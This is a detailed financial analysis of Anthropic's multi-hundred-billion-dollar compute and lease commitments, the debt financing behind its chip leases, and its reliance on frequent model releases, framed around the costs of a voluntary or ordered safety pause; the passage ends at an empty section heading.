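| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases, some from 2026 and more from 2027 | TPUs | Only after a default |
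| Google | About $121.3 billion, minimum | April 2026 to July 2033 | TPUs | Only after Google's material breach |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Nvidia GPUs | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Trainium and others | Only after Amazon's material breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Nvidia GPUs | Only after Microsoft's material breach, or for capacity not delivered |
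| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Nvidia GPUs | Only after missed delivery or availability targets, or a material breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Nvidia GPUs | $34.9 billion if Lambda does not secure its building in time; otherwise only after missed delivery milestones or a material breach |
| AMD | Probably more than $20 billion, not fixed | First capacity in 2027 | AMD GPUs | Only after AMD's material breach |
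| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion, estimated and not fixed | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | TPUs | Not stated |

Microsoft's figure was $31.4 billion in the confidential draft, so older reports give about $31 billion. The sums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimums, while those for SpaceXAI and Nscale are maximums.

Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated sums will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue run rate in the third quarter was about $68 billion. The SpaceXAI deal accounts for $37 billion of the $103 billion and is the only one of the five that Anthropic can leave on short notice. The other four would cost about $66 billion a year, or nearly all of Anthropic's current revenue.

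### Why the published totals differ

The published totals rose from $417 billion to more than $900 billion within a year, partly because Anthropic signed more contracts and partly because the totals don't all include the same things.

Business Standard reported that Anthropic had $54.6 billion of computing commitments it could not cancel at the end of 2025. By early 2026, its long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion and covered 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated data-centre capacity, measured by the electricity the centres can draw. The report doesn't say which suppliers the $417 billion includes.

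The $518 billion in the confidential draft is easier to break down. It covers six partners, whose amounts add up to almost exactly that total: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, up to $84.5 billion for Musk's AI company and about $20 billion for AMD. It does not include Nscale or Lambda. A later draft, which the Wall Street Journal saw in October, raised the total to more than $600 billion, with a further $150 billion under negotiation.

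Anthropic left the total blank in its first public prospectus, so journalists added up the contracts it described. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, a New York Times article by Muppidi and Hirsch, gives a total of up to $807 billion. Tom's Hardware reached $782 billion to $807 billion by adding the nine sums in the table above, using the earlier figure of $114.5 billion for Google. The contracts behind $145 billion to $170 billion of that have no fixed price, because the amount depends on how much capacity AMD and the TPU providers deliver.

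Anthropic's total of $895.4 billion excludes arrangements without a fixed price, which it estimates could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. Excluding those arrangements and using Google's higher figure, the contracts that Tom's Hardware lists come to about $644 billion. The remaining $250 billion or so must come from agreements that Anthropic either did not describe individually in October or signed afterwards. Much of it is probably rent for data centres. No contract in the table with a stated term runs beyond 2036, but Anthropic expects to be paying until 2045. A separate article in Hindustan Times (2026) mentions a 20-year lease on a data-centre campus in Kentucky.

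| Published total | Date or document | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $54.6 billion | End of 2025 | Hosting and computing that Anthropic could not cancel | Business Standard |
| More than $417 billion | Early 2026 | Long-term commitments, suppliers not listed | Business Standard |
| At least $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported 29 September 2026 | Six suppliers, including cancellable and unfixed sums | CNA |
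| More than $600 billion | October draft | Cloud and computing commitments | Asianet Newsable |
| $782–807 billion | Prospectus of 26 October | Every deal described there, including unfixed sums | Tom's Hardware |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | All purchase and lease commitments with fixed sums | EconoTimes |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same, updated | Observer |

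The November amendment also contains a much smaller figure, $320 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) takes it from the standard table of contractual obligations, where $313.8 billion is purchase commitments. The larger total adds leases that have not yet begun and agreements that Anthropic signed after 30 September. These are just as binding, although Anthropic owes nothing on some of them until the capacity is ready.

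### When the payments fall due

Anthropic gave a payment schedule for the $895.4 billion total. It was due to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. The yearly averages below are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
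| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | About $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $447.9 billion | About $30 billion |

The 10 November filing raised the first year's bill to $70.7 billion. About half of the new total still falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

Anthropic will therefore owe the most between late 2027 and 2030. To pay $116 billion a year and keep compute at 58% of revenue, its share in the third quarter of 2026, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, roughly three times its present rate. Contracts without a fixed price would add to this, and most of their capacity is due from 2028 onward. A six-month pause would be much harder to afford in 2029 than in early 2027 unless revenue had grown at least as fast as its compute payments.

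The low average after 2030 is less reassuring than it looks because Anthropic would have to sign new contracts to keep its capacity once the Broadcom leases and most of the cloud agreements ended. But if it wanted to shrink after a long pause, it could let the existing agreements run out.

### What Anthropic can cancel

Reuters reported that about 80% of the $518 billion was in contracts that Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay for regardless of use. That share comes from Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which together account for $413.7 billion. The rest is the SpaceX deal, which Anthropic could leave, and the AMD deal, which has no fixed price.

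The share was similar in November, when about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, was in arrangements that either side could terminate or that depended on conditions not yet met. The other 76% was firmly committed. Anthropic might still have to pay some of the 24%. For example, if Lambda secures its building on time, the condition on $34.9 billion is met and Anthropic must pay.

Anthropic's largest cancellable compute commitment is to SpaceXAI. Under the original agreement, which SpaceX disclosed in May 2026, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either company could leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic has since enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month, which it expected to start paying in full in December 2026. The 90-day clause remains, but neither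 side can use it until the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

Suppose Anthropic discovered a serious danger in December 2026 and wanted to stop paying for the capacity as soon as possible. If it gave notice at the end of each initial period, its payments would end around the end of April 2027 for some of the capacity and around the end of June for the rest. It would owe at most about $21.7 billion for the seven months from December through June. After that, it would save $3.1 billion a month and avoid paying well over half of the $120.5 billion.

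Leaving SpaceXAI would still cost money. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, estimated in June that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, technical changes and slower service. Much of that would go toward replacing SpaceXAI's chips. Anthropic would not need replacements in a full halt, but it might if it only delayed training and kept serving customers. The estimate also predates the larger deal. Because the clause applies to both companies, SpaceXAI could use a pause to take back chips for its own models, leaving Anthropic short when it wanted to resume.

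Anthropic may be able to drop its short-term capacity even sooner. That capacity made up about half of its third-quarter compute bill, but the company has not named the suppliers or said how long the agreements last. SpaceXAI might be one of the suppliers, since its contract would have cost $3.75 billion over the quarter even at the original rate. If so, the savings from ending that contract would overlap with the savings from dropping short-term capacity.

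### A take-or-pay contract during a pause

Anthropic's contract with Amazon requires it to spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year. If Anthropic spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference, according to Mint's *Explained*. Google's contract has a similar rule.

Suppose Anthropic planned to use $13 billion of Amazon's capacity every year, or $130 billion over the ten years. It then stops all training and sales for six months and uses none of that capacity, so its spending falls by $6.5 billion. What it owes depends on how often the two companies compare its spending with the minimum.

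If a minimum of $11 billion applies each year, Anthropic will have spent only $6.5 billion in the year of the pause and must pay another $4.5 billion for capacity it did not use. If the minimum applies only to total spending over the ten years, Anthropic will still have spent $123.5 billion by 2036 and will owe nothing extra. Even a two-year halt would then leave it only $6 billion short, and it might not have to pay that until the contract ends.

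The published descriptions give a single minimum for the whole period, which fits the second reading, but they do not specify whether Amazon also requires yearly minimums or charges a fee for reserved chips as it delivers them. Amazon has built a data-centre campus, Rainier, specifically to train and run Anthropic's models, so it would have a strong reason to demand regular payment. An estimate of whether Anthropic could survive a pause should therefore assume that most of the money is due on schedule, although the actual terms may be more lenient.

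Anthropic has less hope of relief from its Broadcom leases, because once the equipment is installed, it owes rent whether or not the equipment runs. Spread evenly over five years, the $161.2 billion comes to about $32 billion a year, almost three times Amazon's average minimum. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can postpone part of this by paying up to $42 billion of the rent in convertible notes instead of cash, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The notes carry 9% annual interest, which rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets. A pause that reduced revenue could therefore make postponement more expensive when Anthropic needed it.

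Pausing generally costs less for capacity that does not exist yet. Nscale bills Anthropic only after it has delivered the chips and Anthropic has accepted them, and Microsoft's contract allows an exit for parts it has not delivered. These terms protect Anthropic if a supplier is late. If Anthropic decided to stop training, they probably would not let it refuse chips that arrived on time.

### Other uses for idle chips

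Anthropic could keep its chips in use during some kinds of pause. It manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can move capacity from training to inference. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

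Delaying one training run would free only part of that larger sum, because research and internal use would continue. If training, research and internal use took the same share of the third-quarter bill as in the first half, they cost about $6.5 billion. If a delay freed a fifth of this, Anthropic would have $1.3 billion of spare capacity each quarter. Customers already want more than it can supply, so it could sell them this capacity or use it to replace expensive short-term capacity. A delay of a few months might improve its finances for a while.

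This would work only as long as customers still wanted the existing models and the freed chips were suitable for serving them. Anthropic might also need some of the chips for the safety research behind the delay. A withheld release would be easier to accommodate, because Anthropic could run older models on the capacity it had planned for the new one.

If Anthropic withdrew a model and customers left, it could move the chips from inference to training, but no customer would be paying for their use. In a full halt, it could use the chips for neither training nor inference, and would have to find someone else to take the capacity.

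The published terms do not make clear whether Anthropic may resell or sublet its capacity. If it may, the Nvidia chips would probably be easiest to place, since many companies' software already runs on them. TPUs suit fewer users, a point Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA made to Fortune when discussing the risk involved in finding a new tenant for Broadcom's equipment. The Broadcom and Google contracts, which are mainly for TPUs, make up $282.5 billion of Anthropic's commitments and are among those it cannot cancel.

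Demand for Anthropic's spare chips would depend on whether it paused alone. If it did so while AI companies were short of compute, it could probably rent the chips out quickly, but most likely to its competitors. It would then be helping them build the kind of system it considered too dangerous to build itself. If all the leading companies paused together, as Amodei would prefer, this problem would largely disappear, but there would be far fewer customers, and all of those companies would be trying to rent out idle chips at once.

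### Safety halts and government orders

Tom's Hardware lists no exit right that depends on safety. Anthropic could use its 90-day right to leave SpaceXAI during a safety halt, because that right applies for any reason once the initial periods end. It could leave its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier breached them, and a supplier that kept its data centres running would not have done so. On the published terms, Anthropic would still owe these three companies their minimum payments after a voluntary pause, even if everyone agreed that the danger was real.

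It is less clear what Anthropic would owe if a government ordered the pause. Commercial contracts often include a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from doing what it promised. A government ban can count as such an event, but these clauses often do not excuse a party from paying. The published summaries do not show whether Anthropic's contracts contain such a clause or how it would apply to an order to stop training or withdraw a model. A voluntary pause would probably not qualify, because Anthropic would have chosen it.

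Whether Anthropic must pay could also depend on whom the government ordered to stop. If it forbade Anthropic to train a model, Amazon could still offer the chips and ask for payment. If it ordered Amazon to shut down the data centre, Amazon couldn't provide the chips, and Anthropic would have a much stronger case for not paying. An order against selling a single model would help Anthropic least, since it could still use the chips for other work.

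## The lenders and suppliers behind the computing capacity

Some of the firms that supply Anthropic's computing capacity have borrowed against its promise to pay. If a pause stopped those payments, banks, insurers and investment funds that have no contract with Anthropic would also lose money.

### The $35 billion chip lease

In May 2026, the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone were raising about $36 billion to buy Google-designed TPUs for Anthropic. The deal closed in early June at $35 billion. According to CNA's *Apollo, Blackstone back Anthropic's $35 billion capacity expansion in new Broadcom tie-up*, the money pays for one gigawatt of capacity at sites run by the cloud company Fluidstack, with the first chips due in mid-2026.

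Apollo's asset-finance business, Atlas SP Partners, set up a special-purpose company to own the chips. This company borrows in stages, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses Anthropic's rent to pay its lenders. The loans therefore do not count as Anthropic's debt, although the rent counts towards Anthropic's lease commitments.

The special-purpose company raised its money in four layers. The terms below come from The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* and Dong's (董) *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting.

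| Layer | Amount | Interest | Buyers | Does Broadcom support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Banks | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Institutions, including Apollo's insurer Athene | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Not named | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | None fixed | Atlas SP Partners | No |

The Paypers, citing the Financial Times, reports that investors in the deal had no early access to Anthropic's accounts. Buyers of the A1 and A2 notes could rely on Broadcom's credit instead, but buyers of the B notes had to rely on Anthropic and the value of the chips.

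### Who loses if the rent stops

If Anthropic failed to pay its rent for a set period, the special-purpose company would sell the chips and use the proceeds to repay its lenders. Quartz (2026) reports that if the sale raised too little, Broadcom would have to cover the full outstanding balance on the A1 and A2 notes. The Paypers reports that Broadcom promised to cover only the interest. Quartz's version fits Broadcom's accounts better. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, found that Broadcom had reported a maximum exposure of $29 billion. Five years' interest on $30 billion at 5.75% would be less than $9 billion, so Broadcom must be covering most of the principal too.

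Suppose Anthropic stopped paying just after the company had borrowed the full amount, and the used chips sold for $18 billion. The A1 and A2 noteholders would receive all of that, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $12 billion they were owed. The B noteholders would lose $4.5 billion, and Atlas would lose its $0.8 billion. If the chips sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B noteholders would recover $2 billion.

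Broadcom could reduce its loss by taking over the lease or selling the equipment. Its exposure grows as the chips are installed and shrinks as Anthropic pays, so a default soon after installation would cost it the most. Cape Fear Advisors points out that no company in the deal has published an estimate of what the used chips would sell for.

### A larger deal in October

On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, Broadcom announced a second, similar lease worth $63 billion, with deliveries from 2027. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) puts the senior loans, which Broadcom supports, at about $43.5 billion. CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO* reports another $18 billion of junior debt that depends on Anthropic's rent. Blackstone's funds provided half of this junior debt, at a yield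 of more than 10%.

Junior debt made up about 13% of the first deal and about 29% of the second, so a larger share of the debt now depends on Anthropic without Broadcom's protection. Junior lenders have committed about $22.5 billion across both deals. Broadcom's support could reach about $72.5 billion once the special-purpose companies have borrowed the full amount. According to Khaleej Times, the rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that several such deals in a short period would increase the risk.

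### Anthropic's own debt and credit rating

Anthropic itself has borrowed little. Its $6.2 billion of debt on 30 June consisted of convertible notes held by Amazon, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). In September, a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley gave it a five-year credit facility of $15 billion, up from about $3 billion. Anthropic can borrow from this facility, repay the money and borrow again.

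The Business Times also reports that Anthropic may borrow another $77 billion through convertible notes from Amazon, Google and Broadcom. This seems to be money already described in earlier sections, because the $42 billion of Broadcom rent that Anthropic may postpone and the $35 billion that Amazon and Google have yet to provide add up to $77 billion. Counting it as an extra reserve for a pause would be a mistake.

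Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+ and that its junior debt trades at around 8.5%. The 8.5% figure matches the B notes, but the special-purpose company issued those, and Anthropic does not appear to have sold any ordinary bonds of its own. The BB+ rating comes from KBRA, a smaller rating agency, and is one step below investment grade, the level at which agencies consider default unlikely. Moody's, S&P and Fitch had not published ratings by the end of October.

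Blackstone had expected Anthropic to reach investment grade before the end of 2026. It then told investors in the October deal to expect a rating in the double-B range after the listing, according to Infobae's *Por qué Anthropic recibiría una calificación crediticia de “bono basura”* (2026). Many pension funds and insurers have rules against buying debt below investment grade, so a double-B rating would leave Anthropic with fewer possible lenders. Tony Trzcinka, a bond manager at Impax Asset Management, told The Business Times that Anthropic's balance sheet supported an investment-grade rating at its current level of debt. He expected the agencies to examine closely its future commitments, its short history and its circular dealings with suppliers that also invest in it.

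A pause could delay a better rating, but the direct cost on the bank facility would be small. With an A rating, Anthropic would pay 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate; with the lowest investment-grade rating, it would pay 1.25 points above. If Anthropic borrowed the full $15 billion, the difference would be $75 million a year. The rating matters more for the much larger sums that chip owners and landlords must raise against Anthropic's rent payments.

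### How a default could come before the cash runs out

Lenders often protect themselves with covenants, which are conditions that a borrower must keep meeting even if it makes every payment on time. Suppose a bank requires a company's debt to stay below three times its annual operating earnings. The company owes $15 billion and earns $6 billion, so its debt is 2.5 times its earnings. If it withdraws a product for safety reasons and its earnings fall to $4 billion, the ratio rises to 3.75. The bank can then demand repayment or refuse to lend more, even though the company has missed no payment and may have plenty of cash.

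A covenant may instead set a minimum cash balance. If the minimum were $20 billion, a company in a full halt would be in default while it still had almost $20 billion. Many contracts also contain a cross-default clause, under which a default on one debt counts as a default on others, so defaulting on a small loan can put much larger ones at risk.

Published summaries of Anthropic's bank facility do not list its covenants. The prospectus shows that the banks required guarantees and security, meaning a claim on assets if Anthropic fails to repay. The banks will give these up if two of the three main credit rating agencies rate Anthropic investment grade. Anthropic made an operating loss in two of the past three quarters, so a covenant based on cash or revenue seems more likely than one based on earnings.

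Even if Anthropic had borrowed the whole $15 billion, it could repay the banks many times over from its savings. A breach would be dangerous mainly if it also allowed chip owners to end their leases, or if it came late in a long halt, when little cash remained.

One known term does depend on revenue. If Anthropic missed its revenue targets, it would owe higher interest on postponed Broadcom rent, costing it up to about $1.7 billion more a year. It could miss those targets if it withdrew a model or if a long training delay drove customers to competitors.

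### How much suppliers depend on Anthropic

Google Cloud reported a backlog of $462.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A backlog is contracted revenue that the supplier has not yet earned. Google does not publish Anthropic's share, but Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google of about $121.3 billion equals about 26% of the total. The comparison is rough because the backlog figure may predate part of the commitment. Anthropic's true share could also be higher, because the backlog includes sales of TPU hardware, some of which is probably for Anthropic's use through the special-purpose companies.

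Amazon's share is harder to estimate. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that Amazon mentioned only an "amended commercial arrangement" in its filings and gave no sum for Anthropic's purchases. The prospectus has since given the $110 billion minimum, but not how much of it Amazon counts in its reported backlog.

Broadcom does not publish Anthropic's share of its orders either, but the financing programme behind the two chip leases gives a partial measure. Apollo (2026) describes the programme as designed for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for leading AI companies. The two Anthropic deals cover about 2.5 gigawatts, roughly an eighth of that target. This probably understates Broadcom's present dependence on Anthropic, since much of the remaining capacity has been planned but not ordered. In an April filing, Broadcom warned that Anthropic's use of the capacity was "dependent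 on Anthropic's continued commercial success".

Smaller companies are more exposed because they have fewer other customers. TeraWulf, a data-centre developer, signed a 20-year lease with Anthropic for a campus of about 401 megawatts in Hawesville, Kentucky. The lease is worth about $19 billion, or $950 million a year on average, and TeraWulf is due to deliver the buildings between late 2027 and early 2028. TeraWulf expects a company with an investment-grade rating to support the payments but has not named that company. Without that support, a long halt in 2027 could leave TeraWulf with half-finished buildings and doubts about its main tenant.

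CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, has a deal with Anthropic reportedly worth $6.8 billion. Nscale and Lambda have much larger contracts. These companies generally have to buy chips before they can collect rent on them, and if they borrow to do so, their lenders also depend on Anthropic.

### Losses that could arrive together

Several backers could lose money on Anthropic in more than one way. Google owns shares in it, sells it cloud capacity and supplies chips for its leases. Broadcom bought shares in November, makes the chips and supports the loans that pay for them. Apollo, through Atlas, owns the special-purpose company in the first deal, and Apollo's insurer bought some of the A2 notes.

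The International Monetary Fund has raised a concern about linked losses of this kind, on shares, debts and promised revenue. If Anthropic halted fully and investors expected the halt to last, its share price would probably fall at once. Suppliers would then start to doubt that their backlogs would turn into revenue, and junior lenders would start to doubt that the rent would be paid. A company such as Broadcom might have to pay lenders just as its shares in Anthropic lost value and its future orders disappeared.

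The links also limit how far the damage would spread. Athene, for example, would lose money on its A2 notes only if Anthropic stopped paying, the chips sold for too little and Broadcom failed to cover the difference. Broadcom would fail to do so only if it were in serious trouble itself. A large loss for Broadcom seems much more likely than a failure that also reached Athene's policyholders.

### Whether backers would oppose any pause

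Fixed-rate lenders may have little reason to fight a short pause, because they get the same interest whether Anthropic's revenue doubles or stays flat, as long as Anthropic pays its rent. Interest on the A2 and B notes of the first deal comes to about $1.8 billion a year once the special-purpose company has borrowed the full amount. Anthropic could easily keep paying its rent during a training delay of a few months. If the delay made a ruinous accident or lawsuit less likely, junior lenders might even prefer it.

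Suppliers have more reason to object because they hope to sell Anthropic the next generation of chips. Delaying or withholding a release would not cancel their existing contracts, but it could reduce future orders. If Anthropic withdrew a major model, Anthropic would still pay suppliers at first, but they would watch closely whether its customers returned.

In a full halt, Anthropic could pay its suppliers from savings for more than a year. The serious risk would begin later, as its annual bills rose and its savings ran down. Suppliers would probably object well before the first missed payment, because if they waited until then, they would have lost most of their chance to find other customers.

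Lenders have the most influence over money that Anthropic's suppliers have yet to raise. At the end of June, Anthropic had $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from about $50 billion six months earlier, according to The Business Times. Many owners of the leased buildings and chips may still need loans. The money for the first chip deal is more secure. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026) describes it as committed over several years. But if lenders feared a long pause, they could charge more for the next deal or refuse it, and Anthropic would find it harder to expand afterward.

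If Anthropic ran short of cash, Broadcom would have a strong reason to let it postpone some rent, because doing so might prevent a default that could require Broadcom to pay lenders tens of billions of dollars. TeraWulf would be much less able to wait for payment if it had its own loans to repay and no other tenant for its Kentucky campus.

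## How revenue growth depends on releasing new models

Anthropic's revenue would need to roughly triple by the end of the decade to keep its compute payments at their present share of revenue. So far, its revenue has grown while it has released a new model every few months. Delaying a training run or withholding a release would interrupt that schedule, and the effect on revenue would depend on how many customers were willing to keep using an older Claude model.

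### Booked revenue and run-rate revenue

Booked revenue is what Anthropic earned over a period. Run-rate revenue scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so in a fast-growing company it can be far higher than the revenue booked that year. Anthropic's run rate reached $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, but the company booked only $4.6 billion that year. It booked $386 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2023, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

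The table shows booked revenue alongside run rates. The booked figures come from ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors and Financial Express, or are calculated from those sources by subtraction. The split between the first two quarters of 2025 also relies on a growth rate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Most of the run rates come from Futurum. Those for March to July 2025 come from Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* and Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, which give different figures for March.

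| Quarter | Booked revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Booked revenue times four | Reported run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | $197 million | – | $0.8 billion | About $1 billion (December) |
| January–March 2025 | $376 million | 91% | $1.5 billion | $1.4–2 billion (March) |
| April–June 2025 | $787 million | 109% | $3.1 billion | $3 billion (May) |
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | $5.5 billion | Nearly $4.5 billion (July) |
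| October–December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | $8.2 billion | $9 billion (December) |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | $18.9 billion | $19 billion (March) |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $46.2 billion | $47 billion (May) |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $67.8 billion | – |

The reported run rates were close to the revenue Anthropic later booked, so they do not seem to have been inflated. But a run rate is a projection, which is accurate only if customers keep using Claude as much as they did last month, and most of them have not committed to doing so.

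### How earlier forecasts turned out

Anthropic has usually met or beaten its own forecasts. In September 2025 it projected a run rate of $9 billion by the end of the year, according to *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025), and it reached that figure. In December it expected to double or nearly triple its revenue to about $26 billion in 2026, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*, which relays the Financial Times. That figure must have been a run rate, because it is almost three times $9 billion but nearly six times the revenue Anthropic booked in 2025. Anthropic's run rate passed $26 billion by April. The forecast would have been too low even for booked revenue, which reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

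Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Your AI Reference (2026), a minor site relaying Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and the actual figure was 6% higher. In December 2025, Amodei told Fortune (2026) that it was perhaps most likely that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in revenue within a year. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI by April 2026, though this count doesn't measure revenue.

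Anthropic made all these forecasts while releasing models at full speed, so its record is weak evidence of how well it could predict revenue during a pause. It also told investors in its prospectus, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

### What the 80% figure measures

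*Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, an article in the newspaper Yeni Şafak, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. The wording is the newspaper's, not the prospectus's. The article was written in late October, so "the last quarter" probably means July to September.

The fact that 80% of revenue comes from new models doesn't mean Anthropic would lose 80% of its revenue if it stopped releasing models for six months. Suppose a customer spends $100 a month on an eight-month-old Claude model, then switches to its successor and spends $110. All $110 now counts as revenue from a new model, although the customer's spending rose by only $10. The 80% figure would be the same whether, without the successor, the customer would have kept spending $100, moved a third of the work to a competitor, or left altogether.

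The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from models under six months old also depends on how often it releases them. Customers tend to move to the latest version when it is better and costs no more, so a company that replaces its models every few months will earn most of its revenue from recent ones. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, that share would fall to zero, even if every customer stayed and spent as much as before.

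The loss could also exceed 80%, because some customers on older models may have chosen Anthropic expecting regular improvements, and they could leave too. The figure does show that customers adopt new models quickly when they are offered. Whether they would adopt a competitor's new model as quickly depends on how they pay, what the alternatives cost and how much work it takes to switch.

### Why a missed release might hurt

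Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based charges, so a customer can move half its work to another company's model without cancelling anything, and Anthropic's revenue falls the same day.

Many customers already have a reason to consider other providers because their bills have grown so fast. Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, told Axios in June that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". A consultant also told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That story is second-hand and hard to believe, since the sum would be about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter.

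Developers can quickly move work from one AI model to another. Yeni Şafak reports that open models, which anyone can download and run, handled 13% of the text on the developer platform Vercel in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to have given open models their large, simple jobs and kept Claude for work where quality justified its higher price. Anthropic can charge that price only while Claude is noticeably better.

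Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, a Claude model that was the best available at release would have a free rival of similar quality about four months later. Anthropic normally responds by releasing a better model. During a delay, it would have to keep selling the older one, probably at a lower price.

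Prices are already falling. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI had cut its own prices fivefold in July. At the lower price, Anthropic needs 25% more Opus usage to earn the same revenue. According to Morningstar, the price of processing text has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan argues that even a 90% cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. But Anthropic could still lose its share of that growing market if its models fell behind.

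Warnings that AI models would become interchangeable date back to at least mid-2025. Anthropic's run rate was then about $3 billion, and the investment firm Bond Capital compared the economics of general-purpose language models to "commodity businesses with venture-scale burn", according to Silicon UK. Anthropic's revenue has since grown more than twentyfold. It has kept growing so far despite falling prices, but it has always had a new model on the way.

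### Why customers might stay

Anthropic reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year ago now spend about nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left. Anthropic's revenue over the last twelve months was about 13 times that of the year before, so these customers would account for roughly 70% of it.

This retention rate strongly suggests that customers find Claude useful, but it is weak evidence that they are loyal. If ten customers each paid $10 last year, and five then left while the other five raised their spending to $180 each, retention would still be 900%. Anthropic also kept improving its models during the year the rate covers, so some of the extra spending was a response to new releases.

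Large customers increasingly use more than one Anthropic product, which could help the company keep them during a pause because they would have more to replace if they left. Among those who spend at least $100,000 a year, more than half used both Claude Platform, the service for building their own software, and at least one of Anthropic's own applications between July and September. The share was around 30% in the last quarter of 2025, Financial Express reports.

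Rolfes makes a similar argument about Claude Code. He estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of model quality, has a half-life of six to 12 months, but that switching stays difficult for longer. Businesses have built Claude Code into their software testing and release systems and their legal compliance procedures, so replacing it would take more than selecting a different model. On this view, Anthropic could survive several months with the second-best model.

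The argument for customer lock-in is plausible for Claude Code but weaker for customers who only exchange plain text with Claude. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran also regards lock-in as untested, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation*. Few businesses had spent heavily on AI for even two years by late 2026, so nobody had yet seen how they would behave if a supplier stopped improving its product for six months.

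Anthropic has become less dependent on any one customer. Two customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in 2025, but no customer provided more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest brought in about $3.6 billion in the third quarter, twice as much as in the first, although their share of total revenue fell. If one of the five moved to OpenAI during a delay, Anthropic would lose about $700 million a quarter on average, or around 4% of its revenue.

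Demand for Claude has also exceeded the capacity Anthropic can supply. If some customers left during a short delay, others who had been unable to get enough Claude could replace them. Anthropic would most need these replacements if a competitor released a better model, but that model would attract the waiting customers too.

### The slowdown of July to September 2026

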